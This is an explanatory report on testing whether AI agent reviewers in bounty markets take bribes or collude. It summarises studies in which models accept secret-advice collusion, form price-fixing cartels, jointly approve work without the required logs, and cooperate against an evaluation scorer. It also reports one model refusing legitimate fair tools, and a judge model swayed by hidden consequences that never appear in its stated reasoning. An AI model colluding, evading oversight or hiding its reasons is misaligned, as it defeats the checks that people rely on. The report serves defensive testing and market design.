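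One of the two games, *Liar's Bar*, resembles a review. A player lays cards face down and claims what they are, and only the next player can challenge the claim. The secret advice is for partners not to challenge each other, even when they suspect a bluff. A player who follows it is like a reviewer who approves a friend's bad work, except that the player has no duty to challenge anyone and receives a partner's protection instead of money.

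The refusals depended heavily on wording. When the researchers offered the same tools in neutral terms, without mentioning unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the secret advice 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. A worker who wants to bribe a reviewer is unlikely to call the payment a bribe, so a test that uses only explicit offers will probably make the reviewer look safer than it is.

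Zeng and Rudzicz also offered fair tools that every player could have on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B accepted these every time, so it was at least distinguishing between the two kinds of offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools as well. Without this control, both models would have had the same perfect score, and an operator would not have known that Claude might also refuse legitimate payments.

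A corrupt deal requires two willing agents, which limited the damage. GPT-4.1 always accepted the secret advice but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of cases. Claude refused the invitations, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's accepted offers led to a working alliance. Similarly, a worker's agent that freely offers bribes will fail if reviewers refuse them, unless it can keep trying until it finds a reviewer who accepts.

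### How much the simulations can tell an operator

All of these set-ups make misconduct easy. Vending-Bench scores an agent on money alone, and complaints to its management have no effect. Zeng and Rudzicz directly give the agent the means to cheat. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the Opus 5 result doesn't prove the model would behave the same way in a live business.

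The emphasis on profit seems the least serious problem, because real agents have similar goals. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that AI agents now run real businesses, including hiring staff and managing supply chains. In a bounty queue, a worker's agent is there to earn bounties, and its owner may well tell it to earn as many as possible.

The instruction to maximise affects some models. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed it but kept the rules and scoring, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 100% to 24%. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the private channel every time, and all eight open-weight models behaved as before. An operator can check a particular agent by running the test with the instructions its owner uses.

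The possibility that the models were role-playing is harder to dismiss. The models in the July contest knew they were in a simulation, and a model may treat price-fixing there as a move in a game. According to Inc. Russia, Andon's researchers acknowledged this and said the benchmark offers separate observations rather than a firm basis for ranking models by reliability. Petersson replied that people can generally tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can.

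That reply justifies caution, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Petersson himself told PYMNTS, in *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, that simulated safety tests fail to capture how AI behaves under real economic and social pressure. In an early test with a real shop at Anthropic's offices, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 sold goods at a loss, let employees talk it into discounts, and turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15. Sonnet 3.7 is a much older model than Opus 5, but a simulation full of ruthless rivals might not have revealed that it was too easy to persuade.

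A test that offers every reviewer a bribe measures how often reviewers accept, but it can't measure how often anyone offers one. This is a problem only if someone confuses the two rates. An operator choosing reviewers mainly needs the acceptance rate, because a dishonest worker will offer bribes anyway.

### Planting offers in the operator's own queue

An operator can test whether its reviewers accept side payments by sending them offers from accounts it controls. It chooses submissions whose correct verdict it already knows, such as software fixes that fail a hidden set of tests. It then sends each failing fix to the reviewer's agent under several conditions, clearing the agent's memory in between. Everything else, including the $10 fee, the $100 deposit and the wallet, should look to the reviewer like part of an ordinary $200 job.

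| Condition | What comes with the worthless fix | Why to include it |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Nothing | Counts approvals by mistake |
| Request only | A note asking for approval | Shows the effect of the words without money |
| Bribe | The same note plus an offer of $30 | Shows what the money adds |
| Honest payment | Notice that the worker paid the market's posted $20 priority fee | Shows whether any payment sways the verdict |

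If the reviewer approves the fix whether or not the request comes with the $30 offer, the reviewer is open to persuasion, and a larger deposit probably won't help.

The test should attach offers to good fixes as well as worthless ones. If only worthless fixes came with offers, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting every submission with an offer attached. But a rival could exploit that rule to get an honest worker's fixes rejected, by sending bribes in that worker's name. The test should also include legitimate payments, such as the reviewer's own fee or a refund, to show whether the agent can still do business normally.

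The operator can then vary the offer:

- **Amount.** With a $100 deposit and a 10% chance of a re-check, approving junk costs the reviewer $10 on average, if the re-check always catches it. Offers of $5, $30 and $75 therefore fall on both sides of the point where the bribe pays.
- **Wording.** The same $30 can be an open bribe, a "consulting fee", a thank-you gift or a purchase of data from the reviewer's paid endpoint.
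- **Sender.** The offer can come from the worker, from a stranger, or from an account the reviewer has dealt with before. A poster can also offer money for the rejection of good work.
- **Chance of detection.** The operator can tell the reviewer that it re-checks 10% of approvals in one condition and 50% in another. At 50% the average loss is $50, so a $30 bribe no longer pays. If the reviewer accepts just as often, it probably isn't weighing the risk at all.

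Three payment amounts, four wordings, three senders and two probabilities of detection make 72 combinations. An operator can start with one standard offer and change one feature at a time instead of trying every combination a few times. It can then spend most of its remaining trials on the combination that worked best, since a briber would do the same.

The operator should decide what counts as an acceptance before it sees any results. Andon Labs has a useful rule for lies, which counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. For a bribe, the operator should record the verdict, the reply to the sender and the wallet separately, because a reviewer might refuse politely and then approve the fix, or agree to the deal, keep the $30 and reject the fix. It is also useful to record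 whether the agent reported the offer.

To test whether a worker's agent would offer a bribe, the operator gives it a wallet, a way to message the reviewer and a task it cannot finish honestly. The reviewer is scripted to answer questions but never hint at payment. The operator then measures the share of runs in which the agent offers something of value unprompted. As a control, some tasks should require an honest purchase, such as a dataset, to confirm that the agent can spend money.

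The operator should post and fund the tasks for these trials itself, so that no customer pays for a worthless fix. It should also tell reviewers' owners, in the market's rules, that tests take place and that nobody loses a deposit because of one.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a reviewer turns down every bribe in the test. Its true acceptance rate may still be above zero. If it accepts a fraction *p* of offers, the chance of seeing no acceptances in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

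*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 trials this gives 0.99%, or about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials with no acceptances | 95% upper bound on the acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single acceptance in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. For no corrupt runs in 10, S P and Kumaraguru give an upper bound of 30.8% instead of 26% because their two-sided interval leaves 2.5% rather than 5% on the upper side.

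By this measure, the vending-machine results are weak evidence, since four games without a cartel leave an upper bound of 53% on how often Opus 5.5 would form one. It rejected collusion about thirty times, but these weren't independent trials, because they happened within those few games and one decision may have shaped the next. Andon Labs puts the cost of a simulated year with Opus 5.5 at $476, so 300 years would cost about $143,000. Judging one short submission should cost far less, which makes testing 300 planted offers much more practical.

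Even in a small test, trials can easily fail to be independent. Sending the same prompt 300 times mostly measures how the reviewer responds to that prompt, and if the model's settings remove all randomness, it amounts to a single trial. Sending 300 different submissions provides much better evidence.

Even then, the bound applies only to the mix of offers in the test. If the 300 trials contain 30 wordings with 10 trials each, the average acceptance rate is probably below 1%, but the bound for any one wording is still 26%. Zeng and Rudzicz found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the openly unfair private channel in all 100 trials, which would put the upper bound at 3%, but accepted the same channel every time under neutral wording.

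A 1% acceptance rate may also be too high. A worker who can offer a side payment to 100 reviewers, each with an independent 1% chance of accepting, has a 63% chance that at least one will accept. The same is true of a worker who can make 100 attempts with one reviewer, if the attempts are independent. An operator therefore has to base its target acceptance rate on how many attempts the market allows, or limit the attempts.

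Detecting a small effect on verdicts takes more trials than detecting open acceptance, because reviewers also make honest mistakes. If a reviewer approves 6% of worthless fixes without an offer and 9% with one, 100 trials of each are too few to distinguish the difference from chance. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,200 of each. Testing the same fixes with and without an offer can reduce that number, since some fixes fool the reviewer either way.

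The operator has to repeat the test when the reviewer's owner changes the model or its instructions. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are close versions, but one joined a cartel in every game and the other joined none. An operator who admits reviewers based on a test therefore needs to know which model each one is running, or to keep planting offers after admission.

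## Testing whether agent reviewers keep to the review rules

A review lets someone rely on work they have not examined. The firm that posted the $200 software fix installs it without reading the code, because an approval should mean a reviewer has checked it. A few bought approvals can make all approvals much less reliable, because the firm can't tell them from honest ones.

Suppose 10% of submissions are bad, and reviewers pass all the good work and catch 90% of the bad. Out of 1,000 submissions, they approve 900 good ones and 10 bad ones, so about 1.1% of approved work is bad. Now suppose bribes buy approval for 20 of the 100 bad submissions. Reviewers miss 8 of the other 80, so 28 of the 928 approved submissions are bad, or about 3.0%. The bribes change only 18 verdicts in 1,000 but nearly triple the share of bad work among the approvals.

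In general, if a share *b* of submissions is bad, a share *s* of the bad submitters buys approval, and reviewers miss a share *m* of the remaining bad work, then the bad share of approved work is

*b*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*) ÷ [1 − *b* + *b*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*)]

The share of bad submissions probably wouldn't stay at 10%, because bad work pays better than honest work once authors can buy approval. If the share rose to 30% and a fifth of the authors of bad submissions still paid for approval, 10.7% of approved work would be bad.

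The 90% catch rate is also high, at least for agents that review code. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reviewing systems on 174 code changes, each known to have introduced a defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects, and Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. These defects had all got into the projects' code, so they were probably harder to spot than outright junk. If reviewers catch only a third of bad work, 6.9% of approved work is bad without bribes and 7.5% with them. Bribes therefore add most to the damage where reviews are otherwise good, and workers have little reason to pay them when reviews are this weak.

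### Ten episodes of mutual review

Reviewers can also stop checking without being paid to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another during an evaluation cooperated against the scorer. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang studied a much simpler case in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026).

Each pair of agents went through ten rounds, called episodes. In each episode, each agent solved its own task, such as deciding whether a Python function had a bug or answering a question from a database. The two then exchanged messages, and each accepted or rejected the other's work.

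Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) reused the same environment in *PROVE* and published its prompts. The rule required each agent to base its verdict on its partner's complete raw log, the record of every tool call the partner had made, "with no omission, modification, compression, or summarization", and to reject if it didn't have that log. But each agent could send only five messages of 200 characters, or 1,000 characters in all, and the logs averaged 5,289 characters, according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. An agent could therefore never receive the complete log, so the rule always required it to reject.

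The reward, however, encouraged reviewers to accept work even when they had not seen the log. Each verdict that matched the true quality of the work earned both agents 10 points, whether or not the reviewer had seen the log. The agents usually solved their tasks, with a success rate of 87% in Luo's own runs of one model, Qwen3.6-27B. At that rate, a blind acceptance earns 8.7 points on average and a blind rejection 1.3. Because the points were shared, each agent also gained when its partner began to accept. After each episode, the agents learned whether their verdicts had been right, wrote themselves a private note, and kept all of this in memory.

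Across ten models, 93.6% of the pairings had at least one episode in which both agents accepted without the log. Rzeczpospolita reports that this happened in 66% of all episodes and became the norm in 79% of pairings. The rates varied widely between models. Luo and colleagues recalculated them from the released records for ten of the fifty task sequences:

| Model | Episodes in which both accepted | Pairings in which this happened at least once |
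|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 40% |

Rzeczpospolita describes three routes to this outcome. Some pairs negotiated openly, with one agent pointing out that the log wouldn't fit and proposing that both accept to collect the 20 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 90% of its trials. In other pairs, one agent accepted without the log and got the reward, and its partner then lowered its own standard. This imitation was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna, at 62.5%. In the third route, silent convergence, both agents separately decided to ignore the rule. This accounted for 68% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6. An operator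 who searches messages for a deal would miss the silent convergence.

The change of mind is clearer in the private notes. In 98 of 100 cases, a Qwen3.6 agent wrote a note relaxing the rule before it first accepted without the log. Agents that had been rejecting accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time after writing such a note, and 11.4% of the time after other notes.

### Collusion, or a response to an unworkable rule?

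An agent that obeyed the rule had to reject work that was nearly always good, and then learned that it had been wrong to reject it. A sensible person in that position might also decide to accept a summary, so "collusion" may not be the right word for this.

Several controls support the more charitable reading. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) reran the game with three models, using only code tasks and two rounds of messages. When the rule allowed verdicts based on a summary, fresh agents accepted 93% to 100% of the time, so they had no general reluctance to approve. Cahyono also took pairs that had already colluded, lifted the message limit, and planted faults in one agent's work. The partner accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had stopped insisting on the log, but they could still judge the work when they had it. Cahyono calls accepting a summary "a reasonable adaptation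 to a rule that cannot be followed".

Luo and colleagues found that an ordinary Qwen3.6-27B agent broke the rule almost as often when its partner had been trained to keep to it. The ordinary agent accepted without the log in 69% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also ordinary. It seems to have learned to do this mainly from being told that its rejections were wrong.

But the unworkable rule can't be the whole explanation. Cahyono also ran 45 pairs under the same rule without any reward, and in 450 episodes the two agents never both accepted. These pairs also received no feedback on their verdicts, so the control doesn't separate the effect of the points from the effect of being told they were wrong. It does show that agents can keep to an unworkable rule when they lose no points by doing so.

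Luo and colleagues made the rule workable by letting the agents send complete logs, but this didn't fully solve the problem. The untrained model still accepted without a complete log in 47.5% of its verdicts. Some of the logs counted as missing had arrived in a slightly altered format, and a looser check lowers the figure to 35%. Under either check, the agents accepted about 95% of the time when the log was missing. This is compatible with Cahyono's result if agents read the logs they receive but don't insist on having one before they accept.

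The review also stopped protecting people who relied on it. In Luo's runs with the message limit, 26 of the 200 pieces of work were wrong, and the untrained agents accepted 21 of them. They accepted 145 pieces in total, so 14.5% of the approved work was wrong, compared with 13% of all the work.

The open deals therefore count as collusion, since the agents cooperated to get around a rule that protects whoever relies on the verdict. Silent convergence is less clearly collusion, because both agents may have learned the same lesson from the same feedback. An operator can break up a deal by separating the partners, but it probably has to change what the agents learn from to undo a learned habit. The habit can also continue without the reward, since many of Cahyono's pairs went on accepting after it stopped.

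### What this says about bribes

Neither agent paid the other in these experiments, so the 93.6% is not a bribery rate. In a control in the original study, Shi and colleagues rewarded agents simply for accepting, and joint acceptance by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero, according to Rzeczpospolita. The newspaper interprets this to mean that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as getting the verdict right. If so, an agent that becomes lax in its reviews might still turn down an open offer of $30.

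Cahyono tested something closer to a bribe in a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna. One agent admitted that its answer might be wrong, reminded its partner that it had accepted the partner's last piece of work, and asked for the same in return. Partners that had already colluded accepted wrong work in 2 of 27 cases, and fresh agents did so in none of 27. The sample is too small to rule out a true rate of 20% among the colluders. In another test, the colluding agents could have saved their partner 10 points by telling an auditor that the log had arrived, but they didn't do so in any of their 60 answers.

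*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) also suggests that open inducements can backfire. Agents in a simulated accounting firm estimated an account balance, and someone then disputed the estimate without offering new evidence. Across twelve model settings, the agents gave way to the partner in charge, to peers and to a reviewer from another firm, but mostly not to the client's finance chief. When the challenge came with a career benefit, they changed their estimates less and named the benefit as a threat to their independence.

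A reviewer that refuses bribes may therefore still yield to a fellow reviewer who merely disagrees. An operator can test this by having different parties dispute a correct verdict without adding evidence. Under the auditing standards Wang cites, a client's opinion isn't evidence, so the client's objection alone shouldn't change the auditor's view.

### Whether reviewers can follow the rule

Before testing any agent, the operator should check whether an honest reviewer can do the job. It can have a careful person review submissions it knows are good, under the same rule and with only the files, time and budget that the agent gets. If that person can't properly accept most of them, the operator has to fix the rule or the evidence that reviewers are given first. For example, the test results for a software fix may be too long for the reviewer's model to read, the code may be in a private repository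 that the reviewer can't open, or a full test run may cost more than the $10 fee.

The operator can then vary the quality of the work and the completeness of the evidence separately:

| Work | Required evidence | Verdict the rule requires | What the opposite verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Complete | Accept | The reviewer is too strict, or the rule doesn't work in practice |
| Good | Missing | Reject | The reviewer is guessing from how good the work usually is |
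| Bad | Complete | Reject | The reviewer didn't read the evidence or couldn't see the fault |
| Bad | Missing | Reject | The reviewer approves without checking |

An ordinary accuracy score, based on outcomes, doesn't show how a reviewer handles good work with missing evidence. In a market where 10% of submissions are bad, a reviewer that accepts everything is right 90% of the time and will look competent.

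This test also has to let the reviewer keep its memory from one review to the next. Clearing the memory is right for measuring the response to a single bribe, but here it would make almost every agent appear to follow the rules. In Luo's runs, no untrained agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but all of them had done so by the sixth. The test therefore needs runs of ten or more reviews, with the same feedback the reviewer would get in a real market. Each run should count as one trial, since one lapse tends to lead to another.

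The operator also needs a record, outside the agents' control, of what evidence reached the reviewer. Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs or logs that nobody can edit afterwards. Their automatic check looked for a word-for-word copy of the log. In the runs where logs could be sent, 36.4% of the trained model's acceptances that the check counted as unverified had followed a complete log in a different text format. An operator should therefore read a sample of the flagged cases before accusing anyone.

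### Whether reviewer and worker share a reward

A shared reward can be a fee that the reviewer earns only on approval, as in ERC-8183's sample code, or a score that rises for both the reviewer and the agent under review when the work passes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on outside audits of AI companies, recommends that auditors' pay not depend on the result. It adds that independent pay isn't enough if the auditor thinks future work depends on favorable findings.

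Paying for correct verdicts sounds safer, but it is what Shi and colleagues did. If most work is good, a reviewer who lacks evidence still does best by accepting. Luo and colleagues worked out how large a penalty would have to be to prevent this. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrongful rejection costs 1 point, and a wrongful approval costs 1 + *λ*. If a share *p* of the work is good, accepting without evidence pays better unless

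*λ* ≥ (4*p* − 2) ÷ (1 − *p*)

When 87% of the work is good, the penalty for a wrongful approval must be more than 12 times the reward for a correct one. At 95%, it must be 37 times the reward, so a fixed penalty becomes a weaker deterrent as the workers improve.

Luo's team instead scored reviewers' verdicts according to the evidence available. When reviewers had the complete log, a correct verdict scored +1 and a wrong one −1. When they didn't, rejecting scored 0 and accepting scored −1, even if the work was good. Training Qwen3.6-27B on these scores cut joint acceptance without the log from 65% of episodes to 1%, and the model still accepted 92% of the time when the log arrived. The experiment tested only one environment and one rule. The trained agents also still saw the old points and feedback during the game, so the experiment doesn't show whether an untrained reviewer would behave better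 if an operator changed its feedback.

A reviewer may be more lenient if it knows how a rejection would affect the worker, even when the two share no reward. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models judge the same 1,520 responses with and without a sentence about the consequences for the model that wrote them. The largest shift was in DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful answers as unsafe without the sentence and 23.3% with it. The other shifts on that set ranged from 2.3 to 7.3 points, all towards leniency. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 of these judgments found no mention of the consequences, so reading its explanations would not have revealed the bias. An operator can test for the same effect by showing reviewers identical submissions with and without a note that the worker will lose its stake if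 rejected, then comparing the verdicts.

### Whether the same parties keep meeting

Shi and colleagues found that removing the agents' memory eliminated the joint acceptances, according to Rzeczpospolita. But memory holds both an agent's history with its partner and the lessons from past feedback. Rotating partners interrupts the history but leaves the lessons in place. The ordinary agent that Luo paired with a strict partner shows how much feedback alone can change a reviewer's behavior.

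An operator can test whether reviewers become lax because of the feedback they receive or because of a deal with a worker. Each reviewer in one group gets the same worker for ten reviews, while each reviewer in the other gets a new worker every time. Both groups receive identical feedback, and some of the submissions they review are good but lack the required evidence. If both groups become equally lax, the feedback is the likely cause. If only the reviewers who kept the same worker do, the operator has reason to look for a deal.

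## Working out what a bribe must cost to succeed

A bribe succeeds only if the reviewer and the worker both expect to profit. An operator can estimate each side's gain from the market's rules, then work out how large a bribe has to be and how often the operator must expose bad approvals to make bribery unprofitable. The calculation treats both agents as caring only about money, which is a strong assumption for language models.

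### A supervisor who can sell silence

The theory goes back to a 1986 model by the economist Jean Tirole. A principal pays for work, a worker does it, and a supervisor checks it because the principal can't. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) describes the supervisor in this model as finding either hard evidence or nothing conclusive. She can hide evidence but can't forge it, so the worker can only bribe her to keep quiet about what she finds.

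Suppose a worker loses a $50 bonus if his supervisor reports that he shirked. He will pay up to $50 for her silence, so the principal has to pay her at least $50 for the report. The principal could also cut the bonus. The worker would then pay less for her silence, but he would also have less reason to work hard. A contract is collusion-proof if the worker and supervisor have no joint gain from a side deal. The bribe doesn't count toward that gain because it only moves money from one to the other.

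In a bounty queue, the poster is the principal, and a reviewer who approves bad work is in effect keeping silent about a fault. Reviewers usually risk losing a deposit rather than being paid to report faults, but the same reasoning applies.

### One reviewer and one worker

Suppose the reviewer knows that the $200 software fix is worthless, and the worker offers money for an approval. Let *q* be the chance that a re-check exposes the bad work, *S* the reviewer's deposit, and *V* the value of the future work it would lose. The $10 fee doesn't affect the decision because the reviewer earns it for either verdict. The least bribe it will accept is its expected loss:

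*q*(*S* + *V*)

With a 10% chance of exposure, a $100 deposit and no future work at stake, this is $10.

The worker will pay at most what it gains over its next best option. Here, approved junk earns it $195 and honest work earns it $120, so it will pay up to $75. Any bribe between the reviewer's minimum of $10 and the worker's maximum of $75 therefore works. To prevent all of them, the operator has to raise the reviewer's minimum to $75, which requires a 75% chance of exposure if the deposit is $100.

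Repayment makes bribery much easier to deter. If the worker has to return the $200 after exposure, a 10% chance of exposure adds $20 to its expected loss, and the largest bribe it will pay falls to $55. If the chance of exposure is *q*, the worker will pay at most 75 − 200*q* dollars and the reviewer will accept no less than 100*q*. These amounts are equal when 300*q* = 75, so a 25% chance of exposure is enough to deter the bribe.

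Some workers can't do the job honestly. Without a bribe, they would skip the task and earn nothing, so with repayment they will pay up to 195 − 200*q*. This equals the reviewer's minimum when *q* is 65%. With a $1,000 deposit, the reviewer's minimum becomes 1,000*q*, and the threshold falls to about 16%.

| Worker and rule | Bribes that work at a 10% chance of exposure | Chance of exposure that prevents them |
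|---|---|---|
| Could do honest work, keeps the bounty | $10 to $75 | 75% |
| Could do honest work, repays the bounty | $10 to $55 | 25% |
| Cannot do honest work, keeps the bounty | $10 to $195 | None, since even certain exposure costs the reviewer only $100 |
| Cannot do honest work, repays the bounty | $10 to $175 | 65% |
| Cannot do honest work, repays, $1,000 reviewer's deposit | $100 to $175 | About 16% |

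If *G* is the worker's gain before any bribe or repayment, and *R* is the amount it must repay, the threshold is

*q* = *G* ÷ (*S* + *V* + *R*)

Mishra and Mookherjee, in *Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, derive a similar condition for an inspector who can understate a firm's pollution. The inspector earns a bonus of *r* for each dollar of fines collected. A leak exposes the false report with probability *q*, in which case the firm pays a penalty of *k* and the inspector a penalty of *j* for each dollar of fines avoided. The two gain jointly from understating the pollution if 1 − *r* > *q*(*k* + *j*). With a bonus of 20 cents and penalties of $2 each, they gain if the chance of a leak is below 20%.

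In both conditions, only the sum of the two penalties matters. Putting another $100 at risk lowers the 25% threshold to just under 19%, whether the reviewer or the worker would lose it. But a penalty deters only if the operator can collect it. To recover the $200 payment, the operator needs either to hold it in escrow until any re-check has finished or to have a deposit from the worker. Plain ERC-8183 releases the payment on approval, so the operator can't recover it without adding one of these protections.

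### The assumptions behind the numbers

The figures assume that an honest reviewer makes no mistakes, that each side trusts the other to keep the deal, and that the reviewer keeps the bribe even after exposure. If the operator could confiscate the bribe, the reviewer would need a larger offer to make up for the risk, so the 75% threshold would fall to about 43%. But the operator would first have to find the payment and show what it was for.

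The chance of exposure is also lower than the re-check rate if re-checks miss faults. If re-checkers find only a third of faults, as the best systems in Pereira and colleagues' tests did, re-checking 10% of approvals gives *q* = 3.3%, and a bribe of $3.33 covers the reviewer's risk. To raise *q* to the 25% threshold, the operator would have to re-check three-quarters of approvals.

The prospect of future jobs can protect verdicts at lower cost than re-checks. A reviewer that makes a $4 profit on each job and expects 100 more has $400 to lose. Its minimum bribe rises to $50, and with repayment the threshold falls to about 11%. This works only if an exposed reviewer can't return under another name. In a market that admits anyone with a verified account, *V* may be close to the $12 to $15 that Mehta and Deshkumar saw offered for such an account.

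One deposit may also cover many verdicts. If a reviewer sells ten approvals before the first re-check finishes, it has a 65% chance of losing its $100. Its expected loss is then $6.50 per approval instead of $10.

The worker can also bribe the reviewer before it checks the work. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misreport findings from paying one to stop monitoring. Suppose a proper check costs the reviewer $4 in computing time, approving a bad submission costs it $10 on average, and it believes that 10% of submissions are bad. Approving without checking then costs it $1 on average, so it saves $3 by skipping the check even without a bribe. A bribe offer should make it suspect the work. But even if it is certain the work is bad, it will accept $6 instead of the $10 it would need after checking, because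 it saves the $4.

An operator that can't reach the threshold still benefits from getting closer. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, argue that policing bribery can be worthwhile even if bribes continue, because it raises the offender's total cost. Suppose the worker pays the reviewer's minimum and must repay the bounty if exposed. Submitting junk then makes the worker $165 on average at a 10% chance of exposure, and $135 at 20%. Both are more than the $120 from honest work in the running example. But a worker who could do the job for $50 would make $150 honestly, so raising the chance from 10% to 20% removes its reason to cheat.

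### Extortion after the work is done

An honest worker will pay a larger bribe if it has already finished the job and the reviewer threatens to reject the work. It has already spent its $80 and can't recover it, so it will pay anything up to nearly $200 to avoid the rejection, far more than the $75 it would have paid for a bribe before starting. It may pay even more if it would also lose a stake.

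A worker that expects this will stay away if the demand is likely to exceed $120, its profit from honest work. Smaller demands also do damage. If a reviewer charges every worker $75 for an approval, whatever the quality, honest work yields a profit of $45 and junk yields $120, so nobody has a reason to do the job properly. If the reviewer charges only those who submit junk, both yield $120.

Khalil and colleagues consider extortion worse than bribery because a bribe at least acts as a penalty for bad work, while extortion also falls on workers who did everything right. In their model, it can be best to tolerate some bribery, but never extortion.

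In the published version of their paper on law enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) instead recommend maximal penalties for bribery and for actually framing an innocent person, but none for extortion. In a bounty queue, framing corresponds to the wrongful rejection itself. Penalties for wrongful rejections are easier to enforce whichever model fits better, because an operator can at least re-examine the rejected work, whereas a threat may leave no record.

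The threat also has to be believable. Under ERC-8183's sample code, a reviewer earns its $10 fee only if it approves the work, so carrying out a threat to reject it costs the reviewer that $10. If the fee is flat and there is no appeal, a wrongful rejection costs the reviewer nothing.

### What an appeal changes

Mishra and Mookherjee show how an appeal limits extortion. In a queue where the reviewer can deduct part of the bounty, suppose it wrongly deducts an amount *D*. An appeal costs the worker *L* and succeeds with probability *x*. If it succeeds, the worker gets back both the deduction and the cost of appealing. If it fails, the worker loses *D* + *L*. Appealing is therefore worthwhile if (1 − *x*)(*D* + *L*) < *D*, or

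*D* > *L*(1 − *x*) ÷ *x*

If an appeal costs $20 and justified appeals succeed 80% of the time, the reviewer can demand a bribe of up to $5 before the worker does better by appealing. If only 20% of justified appeals succeed, the reviewer can demand up to $80.

Most bounty queues don't allow partial deductions, and a full rejection gives the worker a much stronger reason to appeal. With the same $20 appeal and 80% success rate, refusing to pay has an expected value of 0.8 × $200 − 0.2 × $20 = $156, so the worker would still pay up to $44 to avoid the risk. Making appeals free would only lower this to $40.

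The appeal protects the worker better if the reviewer also loses something when the appeal succeeds. If the reviewer loses its $100 deposit when a rejection is overturned, carrying out the threat costs it $80 on average, and the worker can reasonably refuse its demand. The reviewer may still reject the work so that other workers take its threats seriously.

Mishra and Mookherjee also suggest a way to tolerate extortion. If inspectors extort the same amount from every firm, the government can lower all fines by that amount and cut inspectors' salaries to match. Inspectors still take the money, but firms face the intended costs. In a queue with $5 deductions, this would mean raising the bounty to $205 and cutting the reviewer's fee to $5. Honest reviewers would then earn half as much and might leave. Losing them would be acceptable in the model, where only the amount firms pollute matters,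 but not in a queue that depends on honest verdicts.

### When rejecting is always safe

An operator worried about bribery may penalize wrongful approvals heavily and forget to penalize wrongful rejections. Consider a reviewer that is 95% sure a fix works. With a $1,000 deposit and a 16% chance that a bad approval is exposed, approving costs the reviewer about $8 on average, most of its $10 fee, while rejecting costs it nothing. With the original $100 deposit and 10% chance, approving would cost only 50 cents on average, so even a slight preference for honest work would lead it to approve.

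Penalizing reviewers when an appeal overturns their rejection restores the balance between approving and rejecting. Suppose workers appeal every wrongful rejection, 80% of those appeals succeed, and each success costs the reviewer $100. The reviewer then does better to approve whenever it is more than about two-thirds sure the work is good. This penalty doesn't make bribes cheaper, provided appeals against justified rejections fail, because the reviewer still pays nothing for rejecting obviously bad work.

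Paying reviewers extra for rejections creates a worse problem. In the running example with repayment, a $45 reward for each rejection raises the reviewer's minimum bribe from $10 to $55, which is enough to prevent bribery. But the reviewer now gives up $45 when it approves good work. If the worker can't appeal, the reviewer can reject the work and collect the reward, or demand more than $45 from the honest worker for an approval. *Petty Corruption and Citizen Reports* (Angelucci and Russo, 2017) describes the same problem with officials who issue permits. If the government rewards denials, officials can profit by refusing everyone.

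Khalil and colleagues point out that extortion isn't a credible threat in models where the supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it. For the software fix, an operator can limit forgery by requiring every rejection to include a failing test that anyone can rerun. Forgery is much harder to prevent when the verdict depends on judgment, as it does for an illustration or a market report.

Angelucci and Russo propose letting applicants report their own failure to comply before the official decides whether to grant a permit. An applicant who does so doesn't get the permit but may receive a small payment, and the official gets a bonus. If the applicant reports nothing, the official's pay is the same whether or not he grants the permit. The official therefore gains nothing by denying the permit, so an honest applicant can refuse to pay a bribe.

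In a bounty queue, the equivalent would be a worker that withdraws its own bad submission. A $45 bonus for the reviewer would again make bribes too expensive. But the scheme is risky in a queue that anyone can join under several names, because one party could run both the worker and reviewer accounts, claim task after task, withdraw each time and collect the bonus.

### What the formula leaves out

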